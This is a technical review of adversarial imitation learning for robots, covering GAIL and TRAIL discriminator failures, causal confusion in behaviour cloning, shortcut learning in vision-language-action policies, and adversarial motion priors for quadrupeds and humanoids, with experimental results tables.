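A real discriminator may not learn to recognise the lifted block. If it already uses the lamp, also using the block's position leaves its accuracy at 95 per cent and lowers its classification loss by only about 3 per cent. With an ideal discriminator, the neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), would preserve the incentive to lift the block, because the lamp adds the same amount to the reward whether or not the block is lifted. But this reward cannot help if the discriminator hasn't learned to detect the lift.

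Żołna and colleagues tested the extreme case with an artificial discriminator that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every robot frame 0. On a simple lifting task, the policy scored about half as high as with their own method. It probably learned from the demonstrations, which the algorithm stored, with their rewards, alongside the robot's own experience. When the task included two irrelevant blocks, the policy learned almost nothing.

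### Tests on simulated arms

The experiments used two simulated robot arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer, with 100 human demonstrations per task. The discriminator received single frames without the demonstrator's actions. Żołna and colleagues scored each policy on a hidden task reward and did not report success rates. The reward was 1 for every step on which the task was solved, in episodes of 200 steps, so a policy that finished sooner scored higher.

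Their method, TRAIL, adds a constraint to the discriminator's training. They compared it with a version of GAIL that also has TRAIL's other main improvement, early stopping. Early stopping ends a training episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Successful states then remain rare among the robot's images, so the discriminator can still use success to recognise a demonstration. The table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training. Image augmentation means randomly changing the images' brightness, cropping, rotation and so on.

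| Task | Image augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift a block | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks present | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks present | no | 5 | 10 |

In the task with extra blocks, the blocks started in random positions in both the demonstrations and the robot's episodes, and nobody had deliberately made the two differ. But the 100 demonstrations contained only 100 starting arrangements. The discriminator memorised these and attributed any other arrangement to the robot. Two checks support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the robot's training episodes started from the same 100 arrangements. Żołna and colleagues also showed the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, which it scored below 0.5, as if they came from the robot, while its scores for the training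 demonstrations approached 1. A general restriction on the network would not solve this, because the discriminator has to locate blocks to recognise a lift.

In another test, the researchers deliberately changed the gripper's colour in the demonstrations to imitate how wear alters a real robot's appearance after data collection. GAIL's performance fell, but TRAIL still solved the task.

### Unlearning the irrelevant cue

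TRAIL relies on images that contain no task behaviour. In the first ten frames of an episode, the arm has hardly moved, so anything that distinguishes a demonstration from a robot episode at that point is irrelevant. Let G(frames) be GAIL's discriminator objective for a given set of frames. The TRAIL discriminator maximises

G(all frames) − 1[accuracy on early frames ≥ 1/2] · G(early frames)

The bracket equals 1 if the discriminator classifies the early frames at least as well as chance, and 0 otherwise. When it equals 1, the second term reverses the training signal on those frames, which pushes the discriminator to unlearn whatever it used to classify them. In the lamp example, the lamp would also be on in most of the demonstrations' early frames, so the discriminator would be penalized for relying on it, even if the engineer didn't know the lamp was there.

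Frames from a robot moving at random worked about as well as early frames, and the method worked with anywhere from 1 to 20 frames per episode. The constraint covers only differences visible in the frames it uses, so with early frames it would miss an operator's shadow that falls across the table halfway through each demonstration. TRAIL also failed with the extra blocks when it had no image augmentation (last row of the results table), so it needed both the constraint and augmentation there. All of these tests took place in simulation.

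Later methods try to remove irrelevant content before it reaches the discriminator. *SeMAIL* (2023) learns separate models of the task-relevant part of a scene and the distractors. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) trains image features that stay the same when distractors change. These methods still have to assume what is irrelevant, and *SeMAIL* acknowledges that a distractor can become relevant under some conditions.

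### Causal confusion: when more information makes cloning worse

Behaviour cloning has no discriminator, but a cloned policy can also depend on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well because a driver who is braking is usually still braking in the next frame. A policy can therefore get a low training error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were masked, the same network would have to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

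They reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of cloned policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. These policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the ones without the extra input, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played, so anyone choosing by recordings alone would have picked the worse policy.

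The same pattern appears in driving experiments by Wang and colleagues. Adding the car's past positions improved the prediction of the expert's actions, but the policy drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and a single network learns a policy for each:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

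Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, so a zero hides an input. Training draws G at random. After training, the algorithm runs the policy with different choices of G, records the total reward of each run, and uses linear regression to estimate how much each input helps. It then tries the promising subsets more often. In the car example, subsets that hide the light should lead to better driving. Alternatively, the algorithm can query an expert for the right action in the states where the policies disagree most.

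On two control tasks, the first approach identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. DAgger, which also queries an expert, needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other to perform comparably. But scoring the runs requires a measure of task success, which imitation learning is usually meant to avoid. Images also require a separate network that compresses them into a few dozen numbers, ideally with separate numbers for causes and irrelevant features. On the Atari games, querying the expert did not work. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes these tests for planting the irrelevant input in simplified settings. It focuses on policies that receive several past observations and learn to repeat their previous action, and it proposes a remedy that needs no interaction with the environment.

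GAIL did not suffer from causal confusion in the one comparison that de Haan and colleagues could make. On the simulated hopper, it learned about equally well with and without the previous action among its inputs, although it needed about 1,500 episodes. This is plausible, since GAIL's policy trains on the results of its own actions, but such training protects it from spurious correlations only while the discriminator's reward is sound. On the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance.

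### Shortcuts in large robot policies

Many of the largest robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Engineers start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it mainly by behaviour cloning on robot demonstrations, without a discriminator. The failures of these policies therefore resemble causal confusion and are not evidence about GAIL.

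In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of over a million robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues attribute this to how such collections are built. Each laboratory records a few tasks from a few camera positions, so a policy can identify the laboratory from the camera view and narrow down the task.

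They quantify the effect for two sub-datasets that share neither views nor tasks. The normalised mutual information between view and task, which is 0 if the view reveals nothing and 1 if it determines the task, is

I = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total entropy, in bits, of views and tasks within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one view and one task, C is 0 and I is 1. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and I falls to 1/3.

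Training barely penalizes a policy for ignoring the instruction when the scene makes the instruction easy to guess. *APT* (2026) proves that if the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that ignores it can reach a training loss within ε of the best possible.

This weakness depends on the model as well as the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. Some policies often attempted the task that had been paired with the camera position in training, but the small SmolVLA never did. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained network with others, including larger ones, generally made the results worse. The SmolVLA result suggests that Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go too far in *The Moving Eye* when they call the weakness universal across architectures, although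 they tested different policies.

### Changing the camera, the layout and the instruction

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes in object positions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. Their results for four policies, in per cent of tasks solved, were:

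| Policy | Original | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Reworded instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

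Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. The test moved only the external camera, which explains why a wrist camera helped so much. Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some doubled the camera's distance or moved it far around the scene, and a drop in performance is less surprising in those cases.

Moving an object slightly can make a policy fail. Zhou and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target object had moved by more than 0.2 units, because the arm reached for where the object had been in training. When they removed the object, the arm still grasped at the empty spot.

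The relatively good scores for reworded instructions are misleading. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction entirely. OpenVLA-OFT still solved 69.1 per cent of tasks, and π0.5, a successor to π0, solved 51.7 per cent. On the tasks where each scene had its own goal object, OpenVLA-OFT hardly changed, from 98.4 to 98.2 per cent. On the tasks that share one scene and differ only in their goal, it fell from 97.9 to 10.0 per cent. It evidently used the instruction where the scene did not settle the task. (Fei and colleagues ran a similar test and found a significant drop only on the longest tasks, so the two studies disagree about which tasks depend on language.)

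Fang and colleagues then gave new, feasible instructions in the familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT followed them successfully in 0.4 per cent of trials and carried out the original training task in 78.6 per cent. π0.5 followed them successfully in 13.2 per cent and carried out the original task in 60.9 per cent. This fits goal misgeneralisation, since the arm competently completes a task that nobody requested. Removing the original target object doubled average success on one group of these tasks, from 20 to 40 per cent.

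### Whether more varied data repairs the failures

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes with varied conditions. Its overall score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but success under changes in the arm's starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. They used the same automated process to generate the training and test variations, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of change.

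Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the positions, it succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success from 20 to 75 per cent. Adding artificially generated views of the original recordings instead raised it to 55 per cent. In simulation, increasing the number of camera positions from two to ten reduced success to zero when each task had its own position, because the extra variety strengthened the link between view and task. Tang and colleagues found that combining a moving camera with varied fixed ones helped where adding fixed cameras alone did not.

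More recent policies are much more robust, even without such data. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that solves 96.75 per cent of the standard LIBERO tasks and 80.03 per cent of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent after training on the official demonstrations. Its success rate is 96.2 per cent when starting poses change, but viewpoint shifts and large rearrangements remain difficult.

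These scores say little about obedience to instructions, because LIBERO-Plus rewords an instruction but keeps its goal. In the comparison by *ΔWAM*, π0.5 scored 85.7 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, far above its 13.2 per cent on the new instructions in the test by Fang and colleagues. They propose running a second policy that receives only the images, and exaggerating the difference that the instruction makes:

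a = a_image + ω(a_full − a_image)

Here a_full is the action chosen with the instruction, a_image is the action chosen without it, and ω sets the strength of the correction. The correction raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent, but the model still carried out the old task in 36.2 per cent of trials.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* instead changes the training by adding an adversarial classifier. The classifier learns to predict the task from the image features, while the vision network learns to make that prediction difficult, so the instruction becomes the more reliable signal. The policy still learns by cloning. The method often eliminated the shortcut in simulated and real tests. Żołna and colleagues had tried a related technique on GAIL's discriminator to hide differences between the demonstrations and the robot's images, but found that it did not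 adequately prevent spurious associations.

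## A quadruped that learned its gaits from 4.5 seconds of dog motion

The discriminators in the camera experiments failed because the images contained differences that the robot could not remove by moving differently. A walking robot allows a simpler setup, in which the discriminator receives only measurements of how the body moves. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot, the A1, this way in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, using 4.5 seconds of motion recorded from a German Shepherd.

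The method, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), came from computer animation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, developed it for simulated characters, including a humanoid and a Tyrannosaurus, that had to complete a task while moving in the style of recorded clips. The reward for each step has two parts:

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style

An engineer writes the task reward by hand to specify what the body should do. The style reward, which specifies how the body should move, comes from a discriminator that compares the policy's motion with the clips. Peng and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally, while Escontrela and colleagues gave the style reward a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35.

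The A1's task was to follow a commanded velocity:

r_task = w_v · exp(−‖velocity error‖) + w_ω · exp(−|turning error|)

During training, the commands varied at random between 1 metre per second backwards and 2 metres per second forwards, with up to 0.3 metres per second sideways and up to a quarter turn per second.

### Fitting the dog's motion to the robot

The recordings show the dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. A dog and an A1 have different proportions, so Escontrela and colleagues used inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put a body's feet in given positions, to transfer the motion to the robot. They then calculated the speeds of the joints and body from the differences between successive frames. The policy acts 30 times a second, so the whole dataset covers about 135 time steps.

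A recording of a dog contains no motor commands, so AMP's discriminator scores transitions, or pairs of successive states (s, s'), instead of state-action pairs. Some of the dog's transitions may be physically impossible for the robot, and the discriminator could always distinguish those from the robot's own. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that the method still imitated a wide range of motions.

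Each training episode began in a state drawn at random from the dog data, so the policy could practise the middle of a canter before it had learned to start one.

### The discriminator's loss and the style reward

The discriminator D minimises

E_dog[(D(s, s') − 1)²] + E_π[(D(s, s') + 1)²] + (w_gp/2) · E_dog[‖∇D(s, s')‖²]

The first two terms are a least-squares loss, which trains D to output 1 for the dog's transitions and −1 for the policy's. The style reward is then

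r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

Without the third term, the best possible discriminator would be (ρ_dog − ρ_π)/(ρ_dog + ρ_π), where ρ_dog and ρ_π are the frequencies of a transition in the dog data and in the policy's behaviour. This gives the following rewards:

| Where the transition occurs | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the dog data | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as often in the dog data | 0.5 | 0.94 |
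| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the policy's behaviour | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only in the policy's behaviour | −1 | 0 |

A policy that matched the dog perfectly would therefore earn 0.75 per step.

Peng and colleagues chose the least-squares loss because GAIL's discriminator ends in a sigmoid, which limits scores to between 0 and 1. Early in training, almost all of the policy's motion scores close to 0, so a terrible step and a slightly better one earn nearly the same reward. With the least-squares loss, raising a transition's score from −1 to −0.5 increases the reward by 0.44. The problem partly remains because every score below −1 also earns zero. In their survey of imitation methods, *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) still list an overconfident discriminator among AMP's main weaknesses, especially on rough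 terrain, where the policy starts far from the reference motion.

The third term of the loss is a gradient penalty, weighted by w_gp = 10, which penalises the discriminator if its score changes steeply around the dog's transitions. A steep slope there would encourage the policy to move past the recorded motion in the direction of rising score, which could make training oscillate. The penalty probably also makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise such a small dataset. A discriminator that gave each of the roughly 135 recorded steps its own sharp peak would have steep slopes nearby, whereas a flatter one scores nearly matching poses highly too.

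The style reward is never negative, so it encourages long episodes, as GAIL's original reward does. This does little harm for a walking robot, because the engineers want it to stay upright anyway.

### Three rewards compared

Escontrela and colleagues trained policies on three rewards. The first was the task reward alone, which had two terms, one for speed and one for turning. The second was a longer version of the reward that Rudin and colleagues wrote for the ANYmal. It added 13 hand-tuned style terms to those two, with weights ranging from 10 for exceeding a joint's limits to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. The third combined the task reward with the style reward learned from the dog.

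They measured each policy's efficiency by its cost of transport, which is the mechanical power of the motors divided by the robot's weight times its speed. A value of 1 means that moving a metre takes as much mechanical work as lifting the robot by a metre. All the figures come from simulation:

| | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average speed reached (m/s)** | | | | |
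| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Hand-tuned style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Learned style reward | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Hand-tuned style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Learned style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The policy trained only on the task reward followed the commanded speed most closely, but the reward was clearly misspecified, because the policy earned it by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. This motion exploited inaccuracies in the simulated contacts, and the researchers considered it too dangerous for the real robot.

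The style reward discourages vibration. Suppose the task reward has a maximum of 1. A robot that shakes its way to exactly the right velocity, with a discriminator score of D = −1, receives 0.35 per step. A robot that trots convincingly, with D = 0, but gets only half the task reward receives 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66.

The same weighting may explain why the AMP-trained policy was slightly slow at every speed. Even if the velocity term had a weight of 1, walking 0.08 metres per second too slowly would reduce the reward by only about 0.027 per step. Raising D from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.026, so a small improvement in style can offset a small error in speed. The discriminator also receives the body's velocity and can give lower scores to speeds at which the dog never moved. The policy with hand-tuned terms was too fast instead, and the average absolute error was 0.06 metres per second for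 both.

The learned style reward lowered the cost of transport by 21 to 32 per cent compared with the hand-tuned terms. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to the dog's way of moving, which evolved over millions of years. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the saving came more from the data than from the learning method. Li and colleagues warn against ranking imitation methods by energy efficiency because an efficient demonstration can make any successful imitator look efficient. A method that tracked the same dog clips frame by frame might have saved as much energy, but the experiment did not include one. The comparison also used only one hand-tuned reward, and cost of transport leaves out the heat that motors lose while holding a position.

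The demonstrations also did not reduce the amount of practice needed. Training took 4 billion simulated steps, about 27 times as many as Rudin and colleagues used for the ANYmal. With 5,280 simulated robots practising in parallel, a single graphics processor simulated these steps, equivalent to 4.2 years of experience, in 16 hours.

### How the gait changed with speed

Unlike the ANYmal, which always trotted, the A1 changed its gait with the commanded speed, although neither part of its reward specified a gait. When the command rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, the real robot switched from a pace, in which the legs on one side move together, to a canter, in which it pushed off with its hind legs and briefly left the ground. Another published sequence shows it pacing at 0.8 metres per second and trotting at 1.7.

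The gait change probably comes from the discriminator's inputs, since each transition includes both the body's velocity and the legs' movement. If the fast recordings show a cantering dog, pacing at high speed matches no recording and scores poorly. The policy can then reach a high commanded speed and keep its style reward only by changing gait.

Escontrela and colleagues compare this to mammals, which save energy by changing gait as they speed up. They describe the canter as the more efficient gait at high speed, but they do not report the cost of transport for pacing at 2 metres per second. The reward did not penalise energy use, so training could not have selected the canter for its efficiency, and any saving came indirectly from imitating a dog that already moved efficiently.

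### What the dog determined and what the simulator supplied

The clips determined the order of the robot's footfalls, its posture and which leg movements went with which speeds, but not when the robot should use them. The discriminator never receives the command, so a policy trained on the style reward alone could move like a dog without following the operator's commands.

The task reward made the policy respond to commands, including many for motions the dog never demonstrated. About a third of the forward-speed commands were negative, which meant walking backwards, and the dataset has no backward walking. The two rewards conflict on these commands because a policy that obeys them cannot match the dog's motion exactly. Even with this compromise, the real A1 followed smoothly varying speeds and turns and walked a route with sharp corners. Escontrela and colleagues show this in plots and images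 but do not give a failure rate.

Scoring short transitions also makes it easier to combine motions. The discriminator scores two states a thirtieth of a second apart, regardless of what came earlier, so a policy can join pieces of different clips. In one task from Peng and colleagues, a character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although nobody had labelled the clips or specified when to switch from walking to punching.

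Training in simulation exposed the policy to disturbances. Friction varied between 0.35 and 1.65, the body's mass by up to 1 kilogram either way and the strength of the motor controllers by up to 15 per cent. At random intervals, the simulator changed the body's velocity by up to 1.3 metres per second. No clip in the list shows a dog slipping or being pushed, so the style reward contained almost no information about how to recover. It only rewarded a quick return to dog-like motion. The policy had no measurements of the terrain, and neither the dog data nor the randomisation prepared it for terrain such as stairs.

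### Humanoids that have to run, jump and climb

In practice, AMP often supplements hand-written reward terms, although *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes it as widely adopted for humanoid robots because it avoids manual reward design. In *DAMP*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid 1.2 metres tall to cross obstacles without cameras or other terrain sensors. They added a style reward to 14 hand-written reward terms, only two of which concern the commanded velocity.

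The style reward still helped. Shen and colleagues made the simulated terrain harder whenever the robot covered more than half the expected distance, and recorded the average difficulty level it reached. Removing the style reward lowered this level from 5.76 to 4.74 on stairs and from 5.89 to 4.32 on rough ground. Without it, the real robot also swayed, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together on the hardest terrain. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit, because a policy without a style reward may need different weights for the remaining reward terms, and the researchers found such a policy more sensitive to tuning.

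A style reward can hinder faster movements. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pair of humanoid legs with 12 motorised joints to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used AMP for the first three and switched it off for running and jumping because they expected it to penalise the large, fast movements those tasks require.

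The arithmetic that ruled out the vibrating A1 shows how this could happen. Suppose the clips contain only walking and the weights are again 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task. A robot that runs at the commanded speed, with D = −1, earns 0.35 per step. One that walks briskly, with D = 0, earns 0.66 even if it is too slow to get more than half the task reward, so training favours walking.

This argument depends on what the clips contain. The German Shepherd data included a canter, and the A1 learned to leave the ground. Peng and colleagues set target speeds of up to 5 metres per second for their simulated humanoid, but fixed the target at 1 metre per second for slow styles such as "Zombie" so that the commands did not conflict with the data. Wu and colleagues describe the available human recordings of running and jumping as limited. More suitable recordings might therefore solve the problem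 without switching off the prior. However, *T-GMP* (2026) notes that with a larger collection, several styles that serve the same task may collapse into one.

The evidence that AMP suppressed running is weak. Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that selective use outperformed AMP on all five gaits, but they report no figures for running or jumping with AMP. They write only that a running policy with a strong prior "would likely" resemble a fast walk. Their main comparison is between goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, so the task differs as well as the reward.

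Each of the five policies also had a hand-written reference motion to follow, so even the running policy learned partly by imitation. The reward for matching the commanded speed had a weight of 20 for running and 5 for walking. The style reward was much weaker than the A1's. For walking, it had a scale of 0.3 and a weight of 0.2 in the total reward, so it could contribute at most 0.06 per step.

### Recovering from a push

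The A1's discriminator received joint angles, foot positions and velocities. These kinematic quantities describe motion without the forces that cause it. Two robots can pass through the same pose while pressing on the ground with very different forces, and that difference may determine whether a robot stays upright after a push.

In *ADP* (Adversarial Dynamics Priors), Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave the discriminator information about forces and balance. Motion capture does not normally record these, so they calculated reference movements for a simplified robot, a single rigid body with two feet. From each movement they extracted the velocity of the centre of mass, the angular momentum, the force on each foot and whether each foot was touching the ground. The discriminator received eight successive time steps at once, along with the command and the robot's current error in following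 it. The loss and reward had essentially the same form as AMP's.

The tests used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. A sudden push changed its velocity by 3 metres per second from the front, the back or either side. The table gives averages over the four directions:

| Training reward | Trials without a fall (%) | Largest push with over 80% success (N·s) | Recovery time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
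| Task reward only | 5.5 | 49.5 | 10.52 |
| Direct matching of force and balance features | 14.1 | 66.0 | 9.73 |
| AMP | 73.4 | 99.0 | 4.76 |
| ADP | 91.4 | 115.5 | 2.48 |

The recovery times include a fixed penalty for every fall, so they partly repeat the first column. ADP's advantage over AMP in the largest tolerable push is also less precise than it looks, because Lee and colleagues increased the push in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds and ADP was ahead by exactly one step. The figures for AMP are also slightly inconsistent. AMP reportedly succeeded in over 80 per cent of trials at 99 newton-seconds, but its success rate was 73.4 per cent for a change of 3 metres per second, which is the same push. The two columns may come from separate sets of trials.

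Even so, a success rate 18 percentage points higher is a substantial difference. After a sideways push, the force and balance features reached half their peak deviation in 20 milliseconds, while the joint angles and speeds took 160 milliseconds. A discriminator that receives the force and balance features can therefore respond to the disturbance sooner during training.

Removing one input at a time lowered the success rate from 91.4 per cent to 82.0 without the foot forces, 45.3 without angular momentum, and 30.5 without the signal for which foot was touching the ground. The timing of foot contact was apparently more important than the exact force. The length of the observed window mattered just as much. Success was 49.2 per cent with four steps and 33.6 per cent with sixteen, and with either setting ADP would have done worse than the AMP baseline.

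Lee and colleagues trained AMP on joint motions derived from the same calculated movements, which controls for data quality but leaves open how AMP would perform with good recordings of people. Their discriminator also received the command and the tracking error, which AMP did not, so the force and balance features may not account for the whole difference. The real G1 withstood repeated pushes by hand, but the researchers present these trials as demonstrations and did not measure them. ADP does not reward natural-looking joint movements. For a robot already on the ground, some designs train a second discriminator on recordings of getting up, as *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) does.

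### Motion tracking and other alternatives

The older way to use a motion clip is to track it. A phase variable records how far through the clip the robot should be, and the reward compares the robot's pose with the clip's pose at that moment. The hand-written references by Wu and colleagues work in this way. For each hip and knee, the reward is proportional to

exp(−4e²) + exp(−20e²)

where e is the difference in radians between the actual and the reference angle. An exact match gives 2, an error of 0.1 (about 6 degrees) gives 1.78 and an error of 0.5 gives 0.37.

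According to Li and colleagues, such a reward gives precise feedback at every step, stays the same throughout training, and lets an engineer see how much reward each joint lost. They consider a discriminator's score coarser and harder to interpret, and warn that the policy may learn only the part of the data that most reliably earns a high score. They also argue that adversarial methods still require manual design, because someone has to choose the features that the discriminator receives, and scaling a feature up or down changes its influence much as a hand-tuned weight would. Orsini and colleagues measured a large effect from rescaling, which supports this argument. Li and colleagues see no inherent advantage for either approach in transfer to real robots, and attribute successful transfer mainly to measures such as domain randomisation.

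The usual reply is that tracking restricts the robot to the clip. Escontrela and colleagues argue that a tracking reward would have made it hard for the A1 to move at speeds absent from the 4.5 seconds of data. A robot that takes a wide step to recover from a push also loses reward for every joint that deviates from the reference motion. With many clips, another program must choose which one to track, and the robot's performance depends on that program. Li and colleagues accept that tracking is less flexible but describe newer methods that relax it, for example by adjusting the clip's timing when the robot fails at its main task.

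Direct comparisons on the same data are scarce. The experiment by Lee and colleagues included a non-adversarial reward that used ADP's features and reference movements, and training with it gave a success rate of only 14.1 per cent. However, this reward measured the distance to the average of each type of movement and did not follow a clip through time. The result shows that one simple substitute for a discriminator performed badly, but it is weak evidence about tracking in general.

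*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how tracking can avoid much of the restriction. The team, mainly from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, recorded about three hours of human movement, roughly 2,400 times as much as the dog data. They first trained a teacher policy to track these recordings, with the complete reference pose as one of its inputs. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the teacher's actions from the robot's own sensors and a velocity command. Finally, they trained this second policy further by reinforcement learning. Half of the simulated robots tracked human clips, and the other half followed arbitrary commands with no clip to match. Both groups used the same network, so the style could carry over to commands that had no matching recording.

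The proportion of robots in each group replaces AMP's two weights. When every robot tracked clips, the policy fell over when commanded to sidestep, a movement that was rare in the data. When none did, its torso wobbled and its arms swung unnaturally. With an even split, the policy followed commands about as accurately as one trained without human data, but took longer to reach high speeds. The team tested it on two Boston Dynamics Atlas robots and a Unitree G1.

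Zhang and colleagues criticise adversarial training as sensitive to its settings and hard to control, but they did not train an AMP policy for comparison. Their results show that steerable, human-like walking does not require a discriminator when hours of suitable recordings are available, but do not show whether the same approach would work with 4.5 seconds of data. Even with three hours of data, the Atlas followed commands least accurately for movements that were rare or missing in the recordings, such as fast diagonal walking.

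## A backflip learned from a robot carried by hand

The A1 learned what to do from a hand-written task reward and how to move from recordings of a dog. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) dropped the task reward and used much poorer recordings. A person carried the Solo 8, a four-legged research robot with eight motors, through a leap, a wave-like motion, a stand on its hind legs and a backflip. The motors were inactive, and a motion capture system recorded only the movement of the robot's base, or trunk. The method, called WASABI (Wasserstein Adversarial Behavior Imitation), reproduced all four motions in simulation and three on the real robot.

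### What a carried robot demonstrates

There were 20 recordings of each motion. A leap or a wave lasted 130 frames, a stand-up 100 and a backflip 60. Each frame contained ten numbers: the base's velocity in three directions, its rotation speed about three axes, the direction of gravity relative to the base (three numbers) and the base's height.

These demonstrations are partial because they leave out the legs. They can also be physically impossible for the robot, because a hand can hold it up. To stay in the air for t seconds without support, a body has to rise by gt²/8, which is about 0.3 metres for half a second. If a person takes a full second to turn the robot over at chest height, the robot would have to jump 1.2 metres to match that timing. A hand can also stop the rotation halfway, whereas a robot in mid-air can change its rotation speed only by moving its legs.

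Behaviour cloning needs motor commands to copy, and the recordings had none. They also lacked joint angles, which ruled out a technique that had helped the A1, starting training episodes in poses taken from the dog data. Because the recordings did not show where its legs should be, the Solo 8 could not start mid-flip and had to learn the take-off by itself.

Adversarial imitation can work even when this kind of information is missing. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture* (2017) had already reported that a discriminator needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor a complete description of its state, and that the demonstrator's body can differ from the imitator's.

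### What decides how the legs move

WASABI's discriminator receives the same ten numbers per time step and no joint angles. Any two ways of moving the legs that produce the same base motion therefore earn the same imitation reward. Physics excludes many of them, since the base can leave the ground only if the feet push it off. Among the rest, the choice depends on regularisation terms, which are small penalties on the squares of six quantities:

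| Quantity | Weight in simulation | Weight for the real backflip | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in action between steps | 0.005 | 0.01 | Jerky commands |
| Joint acceleration | 0.0000000125 | 0.00000025 | Shaking legs |
| Joint torque | 0.00000125 | 0.00001 | Straining the motors |
| Roll speed | 0.001 | 0.02 | Tipping sideways |
| Turning speed | 0.001 | 0.02 | Twisting away from the original heading |
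| Sideways velocity | 0.001 | 0.02 | Drifting sideways |

None of these terms specifies a pose, a foothold or a soft landing, and none makes the left and right legs move together. They only discourage certain behaviours, and in simulation only very weakly. Rolling at 1 radian per second reduces the reward by 0.001 per step, while an increase of one standard deviation in the discriminator's score adds 4 for the backflip. For the real robot, Li and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.02 and lowered the weight of the imitation reward to 0.4, which made the rolling penalty 200 times as large relative to the imitation reward.

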